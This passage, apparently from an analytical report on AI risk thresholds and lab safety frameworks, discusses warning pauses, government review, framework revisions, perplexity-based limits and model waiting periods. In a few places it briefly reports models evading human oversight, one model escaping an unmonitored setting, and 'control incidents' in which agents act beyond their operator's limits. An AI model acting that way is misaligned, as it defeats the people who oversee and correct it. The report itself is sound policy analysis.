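Washington showed little visible response in August. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. Claude Mythos Preview had caused far more alarm in April. According to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), it worried governments, banks and utility companies and helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review of new models. Anthropic had described the model as "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity without assigning it a formal level, so a warning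 can influence a government without one. Mythos also came first, so officials had less reason to be surprised in August.

When a company's model crosses a threshold, rivals have evidence that the ability is within reach, which may encourage them to hurry. A pause can have the opposite effect if it persuades them that the company would honor a joint slowdown. Axios wrote that OpenAI's pause might be the first commitment by a leading laboratory to slow one of its own models over cyber risks. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

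By September the companies were at least talking about restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators continuing access to the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cybersecurity Stocks Jump As Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Call Sharpens Focus*. OpenAI representatives told reporters they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google. Astra may have contributed to this, but so did the summer's break-ins. Promises to let evaluators in are much easier to compare and verify than promises to be careful.

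#### Investors

Investors reacted inconsistently to such warnings. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, compared the shares of 13 security companies with announcements from AI laboratories. The shares fell in April, the month of Mythos Preview, but by November 2 they were up 64.4 per cent for the year. On September 14, after Amodei's call, CrowdStrike rose more than 10 per cent during the day while the Nasdaq-100 fell more than 1 per cent.

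Security shares rose again on September 28, and Asianet Newsable's *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains* (2026) linked the rise to a new Nvidia project on securing AI agents and to recent incidents. OpenAI also cancelled a release that day, so nobody can say how much each piece of news contributed. None of these movements isolates the effect of the Astra announcements. Investors who buy security shares are betting on demand for protection, which could grow whether AI companies are careful or reckless. Researchers could estimate how investors reacted to Astra by comparing the shares' movements on August 7 and September 1 with what their usual relation to the market would predict.

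### The charge of marketing

Critics were already questioning the motives behind such warnings before Astra. In June, Daily Sabah reported that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, thought the companies' talk of a possible slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at a hostile public. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just filed preliminary papers to list on the stock market.

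Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks talk of threats to humanity draws attention away from present dangers such as the use of AI in war.

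OpenAI replied in the same article that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. This is the right sort of answer, because a company that only wanted attention would rather issue a warning and carry on. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the critics believe that *B* in the earlier formula is very large just before a listing, and a large enough *B* makes even an expensive pause worth faking. OpenAI has published no figure for *D*, so outsiders can't compare it with *B*.

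| Act | Cost to the company | As evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing that Astra might be Critical | Low in itself, though it commits OpenAI to safeguards and may invite government action | Weak alone |
| Calling for a global pause that starts only if every rival joins | Very low while agreement is unlikely | Very weak |
| Signing the White House accord on AI safety in September | Low, since nothing enforces it | Weak |
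| Pausing training for two weeks | Substantial but undisclosed | Moderate, because OpenAI also had an accident to deal with |
| Withholding Astra's full hacking ability from most customers | Lost sales, though exclusivity may add to the model's appeal | Moderate |
| Cancelling a model planned for October | Probably high | Strongest of these |

Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests raised concerns, including cases in which the model could evade human oversight. The cancellation was costly, and the reason for it is embarrassing because it suggests that the company had trouble controlling its own product, so it is hard to see the decision as advertising. The evidence against that reading would be stronger if an outside evaluator had confirmed that the model was otherwise ready to sell.

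A company's willingness to accept a temporary loss doesn't rule out that it wants a regulatory moat, because it might accept the loss in exchange for permanent protection from competitors. The design of the rules it asks for is better evidence. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits, the cost would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. A rule that applied only above a high capability threshold would mainly burden the leading companies, including any leader that asked for it.

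A developer's bad motives wouldn't make its warnings false. Irregular's tests of Astra supported OpenAI's claim of a large rise in hacking ability, whatever OpenAI hoped to gain by announcing it. An independent test is better evidence that a model is dangerous than any sacrifice its developer makes, though sacrifice is more useful for judging whether the developer is careful.

### When warnings become routine

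A lower threshold produces more warnings, and people may stop listening. Some of the best evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. They concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties simply by warning more readily and accepting more false alarms.

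In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants used a forecast and advice to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. When the advice gave more false alarms, they trusted it less and made worse decisions. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved compliance with the advice and the quality of decisions. This supports the demand by Collman and colleagues that companies attach a probability to "cannot rule out".

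Warning labels can also fail by never changing. In 2002 the United States introduced a five-level, colour-coded scale for the threat of terrorism, and in nine years the national level never fell below the middle one. The government replaced it in 2011 with alerts that expire on a stated date unless officials renew them. A precautionary AI rating could likewise lapse unless the developer reviewed it.

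Warnings about AI models differ from tornado warnings in two ways. People soon learn whether a tornado came, but a quiet few months after an AI warning might mean either that the danger was imaginary or that the safeguards worked. People also know how to take shelter from a tornado, while most can't do anything about a Critical model. Warning fatigue therefore matters more among the security teams, officials and company staff who can act. The OpenAI staff who let testing resume in July despite earlier alerts are a more worrying example than a newspaper reader who skips the next announcement.

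### The police threshold as a signal

Around the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI adopted a more flexible rule for police referrals, which also signals something about responsibility. That signal could be valuable even if the rule prevents few attacks, because users and governments can hold the company to a stated standard. The rule also came with direct contacts that Canadian police can use for other purposes.

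The rule is weak as a costly signal, though. If each referral takes 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, the roughly 200 referrals OpenAI made in three months would cost about $400,000, which a careless company of its size could easily afford. The signal also had limited success with one of its intended audiences, since British Columbia sued OpenAI about seven months after the company's letter to the Canadian government.

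The greater danger is that the announcement replaces checking whether referrals work. Once a minister can point to a stricter rule and the company can point to a rising number of reports, neither has much reason to ask what the police did with those reports. A promise to publish the share of referrals that police found groundless would be a better signal than the rule, because it would expose a company that refers people carelessly.

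### A secret threshold

The public can learn almost nothing from the United States government's threshold for AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

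Under the executive order, developers who choose to take part can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a previous draft allowed 90 days, and an early unsigned version would have made the review mandatory.

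The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified and that the framework itself is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Four months after the order, the Federation of American Scientists could still find no public definition of a covered model (*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

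#### What secrecy protects

Keeping part of this secret makes sense, because a published set of hacking problems would help attackers, and developers could train a model to score just below the cut-off. The threshold can still reduce harm if it is secret. Officials can use the 30 days to find flaws and warn the operators of hospitals, banks and power systems, which would help just as much if the public never heard about it. Any good that this threshold does must come from such work, because it does almost nothing to reassure the public.

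A government can publish a threshold while keeping its test secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, which for decades gave exact limits for encryption strength and computer performance while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She wants the government to publish which capabilities trigger a review, the standard of proof, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and the results. A developer could then predict, before it finished training a model, whether that model would be covered.

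The same agencies have since shown that they can write for the public. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the administration's preferred term for AI, defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise their operator's limits. It recommends telling the government and sharing information publicly. On December 2 the national cyber director's office and two of the agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that they did not name the systems but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. A similar summary of each model review would reveal little sensitive information.

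#### What outsiders cannot judge

Under the present arrangement, people can learn very little from a model's release. The model may have fallen below the threshold, gone through the review, or skipped it, since participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the programme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly. De Mooy expects that companies might advertise a completed review as a mark of safety. If every reviewed model eventually reached the market, people could learn nothing about a model's safety from that mark.

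Secrecy also makes it hard to tell caution from favouritism. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, without outside checks for errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access and finds no published rules for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that such powers could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware reports that the Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. If officials delayed an Anthropic model, the public could not tell whether they did so because of the model's risks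 or out of hostility to the company.

One possible check has also weakened. The government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing assessments of AI models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent head, and former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this change could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings.

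Pressure to publish more may come from Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses and promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's dealings with them. Members could ask for the number of models reviewed and the outcomes without seeing any classified tests. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, according to the timetable in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

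## When and how to revise a threshold

A threshold written for one generation of models can be wrong for the next, so developers have to revise their thresholds. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them often, because mature research on AI risk could take decades. He would prefer critics to focus on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list, rather than on the lack of rigour in early versions.

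How often a company revises its rules doesn't show whether they are getting better, because a company can raise a threshold to avoid applying safeguards and will probably describe that change as an improvement.

### Good and bad reasons

A developer has a good reason to revise a threshold if:

- testers have built a better test, or have found that the old one underestimated models;
- an incident has exposed a danger that the threshold doesn't cover, as the Hugging Face break-in did;
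- safeguards have improved enough to make a more capable model safe to use;
- nobody can apply the wording, because it depends on a word such as "significant".

If a new model is about to cross a threshold and the safeguards would delay its release, that is a bad reason to revise the threshold. A rival's release is usually a bad reason too, but it's harder to dismiss because attackers blocked by the safeguards may switch to the rival's model.

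Suppose a company must add safeguards to any model that scores 40 per cent or more on a hacking test. Its new model scores 45 per cent, and the company then announces that the test is flawed and raises the threshold to 60 per cent. The company may well be right, since most tests are flawed. Outsiders can check when it found the flaw, whether it published the evidence and whether anyone independent reviewed it. They can also check whether the change exempts the new model from safeguards. Here it does, so the company should have to show that the model is safe without them. It could avoid most of the suspicion by keeping this model under the old threshold and applying the new one only to models it starts training later.

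Companies have adopted outside review less than any other check. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that government, universities and civil society should help set and oversee thresholds. They wrote in June 2025, when models were starting to reach thresholds that the companies could rewrite themselves. Google, for example, had already reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks.

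### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on April 15, 2025, with a list of changes and its reasons for them. It expected its models to pose a meaningful risk of severe harm soon, and it was releasing them so often that it needed more automated tests.

The company dropped its "low" and "medium" levels because they had not affected its decisions. It also removed persuasion from the framework, reasoning that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. It made nuclear and radiological weapons a research topic without a threshold, partly because studying them fully requires classified information.

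Another change gave OpenAI more discretion over when to test. The 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 calls for testing any new or updated release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address, and the company's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, so the new wording did not spare the company from applying safeguards. This counts against the suspicion that the timing might raise, since OpenAI's models were approaching that level by June. Outsiders can't run the same check on persuasion, because it no longer has a level for a model to cross.

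#### When a rival releases without safeguards

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

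The clause keeps the capability level the same but loosens the safeguards attached to it. That can be sensible when users can easily switch to another model, but it becomes dangerous when several companies adopt the same clause. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 90, 80 and 70 on some scale of strength, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with a score of 40. The first three could all drop to 41 and still be more protective than the fourth, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone.

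The condition about overall risk should prevent some of this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The duty to announce any change is a stronger protection, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it revised its capability levels because they had proved too ambiguous to apply, which is a good reason. It also withdrew its pledge to pause, for the weaker reason that rivals might not pause.

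Version 3.0 also dropped the cyber category. Anterola and colleagues quote version 2.2, where the category covered models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits. Anthropic had added that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues object that version 3.0 removed the category without settling the threshold or the safeguards. Anthropic continued to test its models' hacking ability, but no result would oblige it to act.

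Applying the old rule clears Anthropic of the most serious suspicion, because version 2.2 set no cyber threshold for a model to cross. The company dropped a promise to decide on one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites a later statement by Amodei that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. If so, the timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic dropped the category in the same month that it had a powerful hacking model ready. It did restrict that model, which suggests that it took the danger seriously but wanted to decide case by case.

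The effect the pledge to pause would have had is harder to judge. It depended on whether a model had crossed a level for which Anthropic lacked safeguards, and the wording left that unclear. Critics doubt that conditional promises are a substitute. Tech Trenches dismissed another Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, as one the company would never have to keep.

Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy by July 8, less than five months after version 3.0, and still had no cyber threshold. This would count as rapid revision by Karnofsky's measure, although Anthropic had dropped the open question about hacking from the policy without answering it.

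### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to make another update before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it had not done so when Astra reached that level. Constantin reported that on August 18, 2026, the company announced a rewrite because the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

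OpenAI was responding to Astra and to the Hugging Face break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what that model could do. An incident that exposes such a mistake is a good reason to change the rules.

The announcement came eleven days after OpenAI had warned that Astra might be Critical, when a company would be most tempted to loosen its definition. But OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing wording on September 1, so it did not use the rewrite to avoid the label.

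OpenAI appears not to have published the new framework by early December, so its current rules are spread across version 2 and later announcements on monitoring and safety reviews. When the new text appears, readers should check whether Astra would still count as Critical. They should also check whether OpenAI must still halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, because a company could keep the label but weaken the requirements attached to it.

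### A study that graded the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve frontier safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have closed much of the gap to full marks without new research.

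| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Reducing risks | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Governance | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |

Thresholds were among the vaguest parts of the companies' safety frameworks. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry.

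The study also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Unless a company lists its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. A company that had stated its maximum acceptable risk as a number would find it harder to raise that limit unnoticed.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. They took their ideal framework from earlier work led by one of them, Siméon Campos. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent applies to a policy that the company replaced two months later, so it is no guide to version 3.0.

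### One minimum for every company

Anterola and colleagues want all developers to share a minimum threshold and a method for measuring it, though any company could still adopt a stricter one. They argue that when thresholds are hard to compare, a company with weak rules can claim to be as safe as its competitors, which then face pressure to weaken their own rules.

In an invented example of this race to the bottom, two companies each choose a strict or a loose threshold. The table gives one company's yearly profit.

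| This company's threshold | Profit if the rival is strict | Profit if the rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Loose | $12 billion | $7 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more with a loose threshold. The rival is in the same position, so both choose loose thresholds and earn $7 billion each, instead of the $10 billion each they could have earned with strict ones. A shared minimum with a reliable penalty of more than $2 billion for breaking it would make the strict threshold more profitable whether the rival is strict or loose.

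California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The law also gives companies some reason to make vague commitments, which are harder to break than precise ones. Large developers must publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks, which helps outsiders judge the change but doesn't prevent it.

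For now, a shared minimum would let outsiders compare companies. Anterola and colleagues say that an oversight body would need the power to audit companies and impose consequences to enforce it. They consider a shared cyber threshold near OpenAI's High level workable because Google DeepMind's critical level describes roughly the same harm. Anthropic, however, would first have to adopt a cyber threshold. A shared threshold at OpenAI's Critical cyber level is not yet feasible because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent.

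A shared minimum also has drawbacks. Companies with stricter rules might relax them to the minimum and cite it as proof that they are safe enough. A shared minimum would be slower to revise than a company's own policy, which matters if early versions are likely to contain mistakes.

### Limits based on perplexity

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for rules that would also bind their competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported in September that Pachocki expected voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards were in place across the industry. On November 22 he proposed a way to measure when such standards should apply, and on November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the wider plan.

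OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that people might lose control of an AI system too advanced for them to understand, even if it shared their aims.

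The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next. If those probabilities were *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, so on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction.

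Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI's abilities come mostly from this skill at prediction, which a model acquires in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI scored its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of their training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the score fell. The perplexities below are based on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

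| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects new abilities |

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a basis for thresholds, because it also reflects better algorithms. But OpenAI matched abilities to perplexity scores after the abilities had appeared. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Reaching a perplexity limit would therefore be a sign that new abilities might appear, but it wouldn't identify the harm that the safeguards need to prevent.

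#### What perplexity misses

Perplexity also misses much of what developers do after pretraining. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and teaching models to reason. A threshold set a little below GPT-4's score might therefore have missed GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology.

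Scores from different companies are hard to compare partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose the log-probabilities for a passage add up to −90 for two models, which means they predict it equally well. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other divides it into 120, its log-perplexity is 0.75, which makes it look much more capable. A company could avoid a limit by using longer tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but a model trained on more code would still do better on a test made of code.

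Mint's *What is perplexity metric* describes another weakness that Pachocki acknowledges. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the score can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove 13 per cent of the avoidable uncertainty, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. Without knowing the minimum, developers can't tell how far apart to set successive limits.

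#### What OpenAI leaves open

OpenAI has not proposed a score for the first limit, but it wants the conditions for passing that limit to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that his proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

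The later essay doesn't settle these points. InfoCom notes that the essay leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, and that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. Perplexity on company code can't measure the gap between AI and people, and the essay doesn't explain what would. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

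### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic's proposal, published on the same day, is a law that would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without people. The wait would last about 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

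Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", though it may still use the model for safety and security research during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait later.

The effect depends on how quickly one model follows another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview came out 134 days apart, while OpenAI's framework includes a scenario in which AI cuts the time for a generation's progress to 28 days. The table's figures apply if work on the next model stops completely during the wait. In practice, people and older models would keep working on it, so the delay would be shorter.

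| Wait | Added to a 134-day cycle | Added to a 28-day cycle | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 26 |
| 60 days | 45 per cent | 214 per cent | 6 |
| 90 days | 67 per cent | 321 per cent | 4 |

The last column shows the limit if each model needs its predecessor's help and takes no time to build. A 14-day wait changes little at today's pace. It would matter more if AI made the cycles much shorter, but it would still allow far more generations in a year than people could study carefully.

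In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes that six more generations might follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days each time would add at most 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law.

Anthropic also has to decide which models count as "the frontier." If the term means the best model from any company, Anthropic could skip the wait whenever a rival was ahead. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which research is on capabilities and which is on safety, although the same work can serve both. Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators with employee-like access, who could check how staff use a new model if the company let them report what they found.

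Anthropic has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders never saw the original date, but it also found that Anthropic's stock market filing of October 26 disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real, though Anthropic alone will decide when the improvements are good enough.

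Amodei also proposes moving some of these decisions from companies to regulators, who Mynavi News reports could block the training or release of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safeguards. Federal law would set the minimum, and in many areas states could be stricter. Anterola and colleagues propose a similar shared minimum, but it currently lacks enforcement. Business Standard points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has clearly defined when a system becomes too capable to release, so a legislature that adopted either plan would still have to choose the threshold.
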